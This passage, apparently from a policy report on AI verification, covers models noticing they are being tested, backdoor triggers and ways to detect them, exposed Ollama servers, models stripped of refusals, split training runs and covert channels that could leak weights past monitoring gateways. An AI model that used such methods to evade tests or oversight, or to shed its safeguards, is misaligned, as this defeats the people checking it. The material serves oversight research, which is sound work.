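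The same approach can show whether a model privately treats a situation as a test. Anthropic had an investigator examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity in audit transcripts, and a second model scored the evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the evidence linked test awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour or whether it made the model look better or worse. The complaint is fair, because an outsider can't correct a safety score for test awareness without knowing the direction of the error.

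### Making the test look real

Testers can also try to give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. UK AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, based on the open-source tool Petri. Models considered whether they were being tested much less often in this simulation than in the standard version of Petri. The institute also ran the simulation with summaries of real tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If a model still recognised the test, the clue was more likely to be in the simulated surroundings than in the task.

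In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used the simulation to check whether four models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the models could tell evaluations from real use. UK AISI has also cautioned that it tests only a limited number of scenarios. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts interviewed by the institute disagreed about whether staged tests provide any meaningful evidence.

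Making tests realistic is especially hard with an unknown model. UK AISI could copy the work of real programmers because it knew how people use Claude. An investigator who finds a model on a seized server may not know what its owner used it for. If she also finds the owner's prompts and tools, she should use them in her tests.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Testers can find a suspect model's hidden behaviour without guessing its trigger by comparing the model with another one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. Since ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one.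 The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for differences in their internal activity.

In one trial, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how far the two models differed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It scored only 0.40 on a backdoor with the same DEPLOYMENT trigger that Microsoft used, compared with 0.17 for a random order. A meaningless string has few related phrases that could lead a tester to it.

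The method can find backdoors that Microsoft's scanner would probably miss. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised training data in one of their own backdoored models, only one of 512 outputs hinted at the hidden behaviour. However, their choice of test prompts gave the method some help. An AI model wrote most of the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers deliberately added a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts.

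They also tried to defeat their own method by training a suspect model to resemble the clean one, but could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. They tested only one kind of attack, however, and had designed the defence themselves. The comparison also depends on having a suitable clean model. For an altered copy of Kimi K3, the obvious choice is the original, but if Moonshot's own release contained the backdoor, both models would have it and the comparison would show no difference.

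## Finding models that run on undeclared servers

An investigator must find a machine that runs an unknown model before she can test it. Most people who run open-weight models on their own computers don't have to tell anyone, so officials have no list of these machines. Researchers can find some of them by scanning the internet, trying one address after another and noting which ones respond like AI software.

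*Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes a long survey of this kind by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. They looked for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, and found 175,108 hosts (machines that answered) in 130 countries.

A new Ollama installation accepts requests only from the computer it is on. The owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting, and some owners probably do so by accident. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Ollama's example for Docker, a common tool for packaging software, makes the program reachable from other computers by default. Ollama doesn't require a password, so anyone who finds an open server can list its models, use them or add new ones.

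### How a survey works

Programs that accept connections wait for them on numbered ports, and Ollama normally uses port 11434. A typical survey has four steps:

1. **Find machines that answer.** A scanner sends a short connection request to port 11434 at every address.
2. **Check the software.** Some network equipment accepts connections on behalf of machines that offer no service. The scanner therefore sends a second request and looks for a known response, such as the words "Ollama is running".
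3. **Ask what is installed.** Ollama returns a list of its models with their exact sizes.
4. **Repeat.** Scans over several months separate lasting servers from machines that were online only briefly.

The first step takes little time or equipment. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that ZMap, a free scanner, can send 1.488 million probes a second over a one-gigabit connection. IPv4, the older and more widely used address system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so one computer can try a single port at all of them in about 48 minutes. Trying all 65,536 ports at the same speed would take about six years, so an owner can avoid most surveys by moving Ollama to an unusual port. IPv6, the newer system, has far too many addresses to try one by one.

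Researchers can also search data that others have collected. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 kinds of AI software. They found 320,102 services in April 2025, of which 155,423 were Ollama. They sent requests to a random sample of 384 Ollama services, and 289 (75%) listed their models. That share suggests that about 117,000 of the Ollama services would do so, give or take roughly 7,000.

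### What the servers were running

SentinelLABS and Censys made 7.23 million observations of hosts over 293 days. About 36% of the hosts appeared only once. Another 13%, or roughly 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. An investigator would do best to start with these persistent hosts, because a machine that appeared once in March may have a different owner, or no longer exist, by December.

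Meta's Llama was the most common model family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. The order was the same whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days online. Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the formats on record used 4 bits per weight. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop.

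A survey of Ollama servers is therefore a poor way to look for a copy of a model like Kimi K3. Operators of very large models tend to use software built for heavier traffic, such as vLLM. Hou and colleagues found 6,077 vLLM services, but only 10 of the 362 they sampled answered without a login. The method works best on small models, which are generally the least dangerous.

More than 48% of the hosts listed a model as able to call tools, meaning it can generate requests for other software to run code, read files or use an online service. This label describes the model, but a separate program has to carry out the requests, and a scan of Ollama can't show whether the owner has connected one. SentinelLABS therefore goes further than the evidence when it treats the label as a sign that the systems are set up to act.

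SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts with standing instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. That is about 0.1% of the total, but the researchers could see only the instructions that were exposed on the servers. The figure also leaves out models whose makers had removed refusals from the weights, since these models need no such instruction.

### From a count to a total

Other surveys have found far fewer Ollama servers. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives less than a tenth of SentinelLABS's figure, and a later scan by the security company Rapid7, which Cornelißen reports, found even fewer.

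| Survey | Period | What the researchers counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Entries in a search engine | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | Every host that ever answered | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers open at the time | About 12,000 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open servers on one day | 7,675 |

TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* reports that the security group Cisco Talos found even fewer, just over 1,100, through the search engine Shodan.

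Much of the gap comes from counting over different lengths of time. The survey recorded 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. If it recorded each reachable host once a day, about that many were online on a typical day, which is much closer to LeakIX's figure. Home internet connections also sometimes change address, so a survey that identifies hosts by address may count one computer several times.

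Censys found that exposed AI tools of all kinds had increased by more than 60% in nine months (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*), so the falling numbers in the table don't show that people are closing their servers. The surveys also disagree about where the servers are. SentinelLABS found the most hosts in China, with just over 30% of the total (The Hacker News, 2026), whereas LeakIX found the most in the United States and Rapid7 found the most in Germany. At least some of these surveys must be missing many servers in particular countries or networks.

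Some of the servers are also fake. The fraud-detection company Vectoral ran 14 decoys that imitated Ollama and two similar products (Lenhard, 2026, *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*). Scanning companies try to recognise decoys, but their methods are unlikely to be perfect (*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, 2025).

Researchers can use the overlap between two scans to estimate how many servers both missed. Suppose one scan finds 8,000 open servers and another finds 12,000, with 6,000 in common. The second scan found 75% of the servers in the first. If it also found 75% of all open servers, there are 16,000 in total, and both scans missed 2,000. The estimate is too low if both scans tend to miss the same servers, as they would if both checked only port 11434.

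Internet scans can't be used to estimate how many computers run models without accepting outside connections. A count of 25,000 open servers would imply 250,000 Ollama installations if one in ten is open to the internet, and 25 million if one in a thousand is. The scans provide no evidence for choosing between these figures, because a computer behind an ordinary home router or company firewall looks the same to a scan whether or not it runs a model.

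The models on hidden machines may also differ from those on open ones. Someone with stolen weights has good reason to keep Ollama's default setting, put the server on a private network or require a password. Finding no stolen models on 175,000 open hosts would therefore be weak evidence that no one was running any. These scans also can't detect hidden training.

### Model names and uninvited guests

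Surveys do not verify model names. Rapid7 found names such as "gpt-4o" and "claude-3-opus" on 1,190 servers, although OpenAI and Anthropic have never published those models' weights. The entries are probably renamed small models. A thief could just as easily store the weights of Quillmere's fictional Heron 2 under the name "llama3".

File size is a useful check on a model's name. Heron 2 has 2 trillion parameters and would take up about a terabyte even at 4 bits per weight, so a 5-gigabyte file with its name would be something else. A one-terabyte file called "llama3" would deserve a closer look. But an operator who alters the server software can make it report any size.

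An investigator who finds a suspicious model on a server cannot assume that the owner installed it. Rapid7 found signs of strangers' activity on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it studied, or 54.8%. On 3,091 of them, somebody had left markers with names such as "zzvitals-beacon", apparently after checking that the server would accept commands.

About 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. For these models, the server only forwards requests.

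### Published models and their copies

Most of the models on these servers started out on a hub, a website where developers publish weights for others to download. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, had 2 million models by August 2025, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

Some of these models have been altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for words that makers of such models use, then had GPT-5 classify the 17,727 results. They identified 12,360 repositories (project pages) connected with removing safety training between January 2024 and early March 2026. These included 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies. Most of the rest were either blends of several models or datasets for removing refusals.

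The total is about 0.6% of the number of models on the hub in August 2025. It could be too high or too low, because nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand and a search for telltale words misses altered models uploaded under innocent names. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) instead traced connections between models and identified about 11,000 uncensored ones.

Removing a model's refusals used to require some knowledge of its internals. One common technique is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppress it. In November 2025 a free program called Heretic reduced the work to a single command. People published about 89 newly altered models a month before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

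Hubs mainly check for malicious files. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a user opens the file and might steal passwords. Scanners look for known viruses and suspicious commands. A model that gives instructions for making a weapon can pass such a scan, because its weights are numbers and contain no commands. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) describes Hugging Face's defences against malicious models as incomplete or not widely adopted, even for the risks they were meant to address. Testing every model's behaviour would cost far more than scanning its file and would risk false alarms.

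Suppose Quillmere registers and publishes a small model called Heron Mini (also fictional). One user removes its refusals, a second compresses the result into several formats, and a third uploads one of these to Ollama's own library, from which thousands of people download it. The register's only entry, for the original release, is still correct. Nobody has to contact Quillmere or the regulator for any of the later steps, and each altered or compressed file has a different hash from the one on record. The hubs can count downloads but not the copies people make afterwards.

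Garcia and colleagues found that other users had repackaged each altered model an average of 2.4 times, and that one producer's 192 models had led to about 1,800 compressed copies. Deleting the original does not remove these copies. The account Triangle104, which had published 936 of the compressed copies, later disappeared from Hugging Face with its models, but anyone who had already downloaded them could keep using them or upload them elsewhere.

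A register could still record more than the first release. Garcia and colleagues could identify the original model family of nearly 94% of the repositories, largely because uploaders name the model they started from. Three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies. A regulator could ask hubs to pass on this information, and a few large accounts would supply much of it. The resulting record would cover only published models whose uploaders label them honestly, and it would not track copies after they are downloaded.

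### Privacy and the law

Surveys are most useful for warning people. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, they could search for open servers that listed it and notify the owners. Durumeric and colleagues note that several governments, including Britain's, already use internet scans to warn organisations about other security risks. Reaching every owner would be difficult. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. A cloud company can contact a customer or shut down a rented machine, but officials often have no similar way to deal with a computer in somebody's home.

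Home users also have the strongest objection to being scanned. About 56% of the hosts were on fixed telecom networks, which include household connections. A list of models can reveal that someone in the house uses a chatbot for sexual role-play, and the standing instructions may reveal much more. Many people run their own models because they don't want a company to read their conversations. An internet address can be personal data under European Union law, so anyone who stores it with a list of models needs a legal basis.

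The law on access is less clear. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access to computers, but it is arguable whether leaving a server without a password authorises everyone to connect. Requesting a list of models is easier to defend than running one, which uses the owner's electricity and computing time. Rapid7 sent no prompts to the models it found. Hou and colleagues sent requests to the functions for copying, creating and deleting models, and the delete function responded in 109 of 384 cases. A response doesn't mean that a model was lost, but a regulator should not risk deleting other people's models.

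A list of names is not enough to identify a model or show whether it is dangerous. An investigator also needs the model's answers, which she can get only by using somebody else's machine, so she should first have the owner's consent or a court order. To persuade a judge, she would need more evidence than a name on a list, such as an unexpectedly large file or a link to an attack.

Durumeric and colleagues recommend that researchers use existing data where possible, scan no more than necessary, publish their contact details and let owners opt out. Opt-outs suit academic research but not a search for rogue models, since the people running those models could ask to be left out. Durumeric and colleagues accept that exceptions may be justified when researchers are tracking a particular attacker. Owners can also block scanners themselves, though *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine*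 (2024) cautions that many scanners' addresses may remain unknown.

Criminals already run their own surveys. Vectoral's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours. Over four weeks, about three-quarters of all requests were for model lists, version numbers and similar details, and only about 6% of the addresses sending requests were used to try to generate anything with a model. An official survey would add little to the danger owners already face, provided officials published totals and kept the servers' addresses private.

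## Detecting training runs split to stay below a threshold

Internet scans can find a model that somebody is running, but not one still in training. The obvious place to look for a large training run is in the data centres that rent out chips. A developer who wants to stay off a register can frustrate that search by splitting the run so that each part stays below the reporting threshold.

Compute structuring means splitting an AI training run among several providers so that each part stays below a threshold. Banks have long dealt with the same trick. An American bank must report a cash deposit of more than $10,000, so a criminal with $45,000 might deposit $9,000 at each of five banks. Investigators call this structuring, and it is an offence in itself. In AI training, suppose the fictional Quillmere AI needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train Heron 2 and buys a fifth of them from each of five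 cloud companies. Each company would record 2.4 × 10^25 operations, well below a threshold of 10^26.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that officials could catch Quillmere. They consider three tactics:

- The developer trains for a while with one provider, saves the half-trained weights and continues with another. This is the simplest option, because the training itself hardly changes.
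- Several accounts or providers each train a copy of the model on different data at the same time, and the copies regularly exchange updates.
- The developer disguises training as other work, such as a weather simulation or a chatbot service, for example by adding fake internet traffic.

### How the detector would work

The proposal assumes that a cloud provider knows which chips a customer has reserved and for how long, how much data moves between servers and to the outside, and how much energy the job uses. Providers already collect most of this to run their equipment, and they also hold customers' names, billing details and internet addresses. The proposal does not require them to read customers' code or data.

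The detector first classifies any job that a customer declares to be training as training. It compares every other job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and traffic between servers. A job above all three counts as training, a job above one or two as potential training, and a job below all three as something else. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for a single job, so that the detector also catches the parts of a split run.

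The detector then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed is too high, an official inspects the customer. Quillmere's five jobs would each exceed 10^24 operations and together exceed 10^26, so the detector would flag the company if it had the records of all five providers.

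Seferis and Fist want the speed limit to make an undetected frontier run take at least three years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10^26 operations, that requires a limit of about 10^18 operations a second, the useful output of roughly 2,600 H100 chips.

They argue that disguising a training job would fail because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs. Copies of a model that train side by side also have to exchange data. Two copies of a trillion-parameter model (at two bytes per parameter) would normally exchange about two terabytes at every update. Newer methods reduce this about 500-fold, but the traffic still averages four gigabytes per training step, sent at regular intervals that a provider might recognise.

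### What "likely feasible" rests on

Seferis and Fist did not build or test the detector, and they give no error rates. Their conclusion follows from assumptions about providers and developers. The paper appeared in March 2026, but its newest sources date from August 2024.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since tested the sorting step in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip and took readings every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier labelled 30-second stretches of activity with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. A provider could combine many of these labels over a long job to reduce errors, though this would help less if the classifier kept mislabelling the same kind of work.

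Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training jobs and retraining the classifier to recognise them. The classifier's accuracy averaged 95.2% on disguises it had not seen, but it detected only 43% to 87% of the training when the disguise's designer had studied its previous version. It did best on training spread over several chips, detecting at least 99.6% of the disguised jobs. However, the largest machines in the trial had eight chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

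Nobody has measured how well the detector would link jobs, which is the most important step in detecting split runs. As designed, it doesn't check whether one job passed its weights to the next, so a company that trained 100 unrelated models with 10^24 operations each would look the same as one that had split a single run into 100 parts. An inspector could probably tell the difference from the company's records, but would have to visit to see them.

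The detector can miss a run split into many small jobs because it discards any job below all three limits before adding up the rest. Seferis and Fist expect each part of a split frontier run to be large enough to notice, but they acknowledge that detection would become much harder if developers could combine many small jobs with very little communication.

### Several providers, or a private data centre

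In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) consider it fairly easy to detect a run divided among one company's data centres, since the company can see all the parts. When a developer uses several companies, none of them can calculate the total. Seferis and Fist therefore assume that providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Without such reporting, the detector would miss Quillmere. They concede that the reporting is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to cooperate.

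*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, is more optimistic. It would require a licence for training near the threshold, to stop a firm from splitting its order between two cloud companies, and audits of large data centres. It calls the remaining problem "shallow". But a provider that receives half an order sees a job well below the threshold and has no reason to ask for a licence unless it knows about the other half.

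Traffic between providers may help reveal a split training run. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś and colleagues (2025) suggest looking at how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which addresses, but they expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. Copies of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably mask even that pattern.

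The detector also adds up jobs by customer, so if Quillmere set up five shell companies, it would count five customers. Egan and Heim (2023) warn of this tactic in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. To defeat it, officials need to know who owns each company, not just the name on the account.

A developer that owns its chips, as Google and Meta do, would keep the records of its own activity. Rahman and Tajdari say that an owner who controls all the software could send false readings. Their classifier would work in that case only if the chips contained protected hardware that stopped the owner from altering the readings or replacing the monitoring program.

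An inspector could instead measure a data centre's power use with a meter the owner does not control. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the rhythm of training, in which chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and communication. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false positive rate of 1%. Against the best disguise they found, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day. In small trials, that disguise raised the computing needed by 93% to 267%. They have not tried the method on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm triggers it too. The inspector must also know that the data centre exists.

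### Training across many small sites

In May 2026, Rahman examined the case that Seferis and Fist found hardest. He concluded that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold by training across many small sites connected over the internet, though this would cost more than training in one data centre.

The finding comes from a simulation by Rahman, who says his figures become much less certain above 10^26 operations. The largest published run of the kind he models, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about one two-hundredth of that. But Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters, while the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite went no higher than about 1 billion, so their doubt about whether the technique would scale has less support than it did in 2024.

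Rahman's assessment of possible countermeasures is more useful to a regulator than the feasibility result:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
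| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration of clusters by memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Monitoring internet traffic is a poor way to detect split training runs because most traffic is encrypted and a small site may need no more bandwidth than a household. A government would have to slow everyone's connection far below current levels to hinder such training.

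A chip register works better because training split across many sites is inefficient and so needs more chips. Rahman would add location checks, in which a chip responds to a signal from a known server and the delay shows the farthest away it could be. If many chips stopped responding at once, officials would have a reason to investigate. But existing chips lack this feature, and most cannot have it added later, so older hardware will remain a gap for years.

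Whistleblowing is the cheapest option and needs no new technology. An operation with hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman bases the proposal on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting smuggled chips, and Rahman wants rewards for reporting unauthorised training too. A national programme has little reach over a foreign government's own project, which explains the low rating against states.

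Large purchases of chips and equipment also leave financial records. Once investigators have a suspect, inspecting one site could reveal the others. But Rahman advises inspecting several at the same time, because some training methods allow a run to continue after it loses a site.

Rahman's main change to the rules is to require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Earlier proposals, including the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, define a cluster by its speed alone, so a site with slow chips and plenty of memory can hold a larger model while remaining below the limit. He estimates that the change would make an illicit run of 10^25 operations about 50% more expensive and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Evasion would still be possible, but more sites mean more staff and more purchases for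 investigators to notice.

Rahman's claim that the burden would be low looks outdated. He says that ordinary eight-chip servers fall well below the limit, which is true of H100 servers, with 640 gigabytes of memory. But a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes and exceeds both the memory and speed limits, so a laboratory with just one would have to register. Another passage in the paper gives the memory limit as 4,000 gigabytes, which would put the B200 server under the memory limit but still over the speed limit.

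### What cloud companies would have to know and share

For the detector to catch Quillmere, each provider would need to know who ultimately owns the customer, how many chips it used and for how long, and whether its jobs exchanged data with other sites. The providers would then have to send this information to someone who could add up the chip use. Seferis and Fist suggest using identifiers in place of names. Every provider would have to use the same identifier for the same owner, so a public body would probably need to issue them.

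No American rule requires all this. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers under a written programme and to report those that trained large models, according to JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). The consultation closed that April. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the proposal as under consideration. Even if adopted, the rule would not cover a domestic company that split a run.

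*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, allows case-by-case review of applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The rule reverses part of BIS's 2009 decision that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS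 Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in its calculations. That equals about 760 H100s, which would take roughly a year to perform 10^25 operations. BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they operate as a unit, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among its own connected buildings. A customer that rented 700 chips from each of five unrelated companies might still stay below the threshold at each, because the rule creates no shared record. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

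### Confidentiality and false alarms

Computing records can reveal when a company is training a new model and roughly how large it will be, and cloud companies may compete with their customers. Seferis and Fist reply that the detector needs no code or training data, and Rahman and Tajdari's readings likewise reveal nothing about a model's contents. But replacing customers' names with identifiers offers less protection than it seems to, because so few companies train at this scale that a rival could guess the name. It would be safer for providers to report to a regulator than to one another.

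i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the Commerce Department's proposal had an incoherent scope, gave too little guidance on what a compliant programme would require, and did not account for which companies have access to customer information. The last objection matters for detecting split training runs, because a provider that sells through a reseller may not know who is using its chips.

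Ordinary large jobs would also set off the detector, since a single high reading is enough to mark a job as potential training. A company serving customers with a little over 40 copies of Kimi K3, each on 64 chips as fast as an H100, would reach the limit of 2,600 chips without training anything. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they think an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a missed run, and because few companies can afford frontier training. This is reasonable if there are a few dozen suspects a year and most can show an inspector what they were running, but not if lower limits produced thousands of suspects.

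### Thresholds that age

Seferis and Fist expect the computing needed for a given level of ability to drop about threefold a year, so the detector's limits would have to fall with it. They say the method would still work with lower numbers. But lowering the speed limit at the same rate would take it from 2,600 H100s to about 290 in two years. Many more customers could rent that many chips, and from many more providers, whereas Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers matter.

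Heim and colleagues point out that each new generation of frontier models has usually needed about ten times as much computing power as the last. If officials care only about the newest models, they can raise the threshold over time, and anyone trying to evade it would then have to hide a larger run.

The speed of progress also determines how long a developer can afford to take. Rahman uses this formula:

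longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of chip efficiency + growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of spending)

A rival who starts later with better chips and more money will overtake a training run that lasts too long. Rahman puts current growth at 1.37-fold, threefold and 3.5-fold a year, equivalent to continuous rates of about 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25. These add up to 2.67, and the reciprocal gives a maximum useful length of 0.375 years, or four and a half months. If a treaty slowed progress as much as Rahman assumes, the maximum would be about two years. Slowing AI down would therefore give evaders more time, though still less than the three years that Seferis and Fist want to impose.

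### Training that starts from somebody else's model

Some proposals count only the original training of a model, so they would miss a developer who improves a downloaded open-weight model. Seferis and Fist say their detector would miss someone removing safeguards from such a model with little computing. They considered this mainly a future problem because they thought the models of 2024 were arguably safe, and because starting from one would save little if dangerous abilities required a hundred times more computing. Their argument is weaker now that developers have published the weights of much stronger models, such as Kimi K3.

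Lawmakers can also count later training. California's SB 53 includes a developer's fine-tuning in the total, and the draft treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 operations for fine-tuning. The treaty's limit would be hard to enforce, because Seferis and Fist's detector would only start to count a job as large at 10^24 operations, ten times that limit.

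## Finding undeclared data centres and undeclared work in known ones

Adding up a developer's orders from several cloud companies helps only if officials know which data centres exist and what their chips are doing. A government determined to break a treaty could lie about both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the inspectors' job into three tasks: checking declared work, finding undeclared work in known data centres, and finding unknown data centres.

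Baker and colleagues consider rules on work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, and describe six largely separate sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They think states could start using the human sources with little preparation, but expect that a determined state could get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

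### Repeating part of a declared training run

Much of this work goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training, while the developer keeps a record of the data and settings. An inspector could then load one snapshot, repeat the training that followed, and check that the result matched the next snapshot. If the fictional Quillmere AI saved 1,000 snapshots while training Heron 2, repeating ten of the intervals between them would take about 1% of the computing used in the original training.

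A match is good evidence that Quillmere did the training it declared, but its chips may also have done other work. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s, which at 40% of peak speed would perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. It declares a run of 8 × 10^24, and the inspector's samples all match. The remaining 2.4 × 10^24 operations would be more than twice the limit in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues.

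Quillmere could reply that its chips had reached only 31% of their peak, which is within the normal range. Baker and colleagues suggest testing this claim with power meters, which would give an estimate of how much work the chips did. The inspector would also need to know how efficiently the declared job should have run and how much power it should have drawn, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

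### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Hidden work is usually of little use until its results leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use this to look for undeclared work in a known data centre. Their design, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, works as follows:

1. The operator isolates the cluster, so that all data has to pass through a monitored gateway. Physical security has to stop anyone from adding a cable or a radio transmitter.
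2. Every packet of data has technical fields whose values the sender can choose, and a cheat could use them as a code. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed timetable, so that their timing carries no message either. The operator and the inspector generate the random numbers together, each committing to a number before seeing the other's.
3. The gateway calculates a hash of each group of packets and sends the inspector only the hashes. The operator stores the data.
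4. A glass splitter divides the light in the outgoing fibre, which gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The operator can then confirm that it contains hashes and nothing else.
5. Months later, the inspector can pick any hash and demand the matching data. The operator supplies it to a secure facility, where software checks whether the declared work explains it.

The operator can't change the data later without detection, because altered data would have a different hash. Suppose Quillmere secretly trained a model on a cluster and sent the weights elsewhere, but said the cluster had only answered customers' questions. The hashes would cover about a terabyte of outgoing data that wasn't part of any customer's conversation.

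With the splitters, neither side has to trust the other's chips, which matters because an attacker can alter a chip during manufacture in ways that are nearly impossible to detect.

The largest remaining gap is that an operator could hide data in the model's answers. Repeating the same computation can give slightly different results, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. An inspector has to tolerate these small differences, so an operator could choose among them to encode the data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could hide about 0.1 bits. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 in less than four days.

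This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Developers could close the gap by making computations exactly repeatable, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has already released software for this. The other leaks are much smaller. The same operator could send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at the normal rate, so sending Kimi K3 this way would take about 34 million years.

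But some valuable results contain very little data. People running a secret experiment might only need to learn whether a new training method worked, which takes one bit. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their gateway can't stop such a result from getting out and that inspectors would need to monitor the chips' activity as well. They also leave incoming data almost unrestricted.

### Recomputing random samples

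Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what happens after an inspector demands the data. The general rule is to record everything and check a random sample:

1. The inspector sends a random selection of hashes through a one-way link into a sealed room inside the operator's own data centre.
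2. The operator supplies the matching data, a statement of what it was, and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
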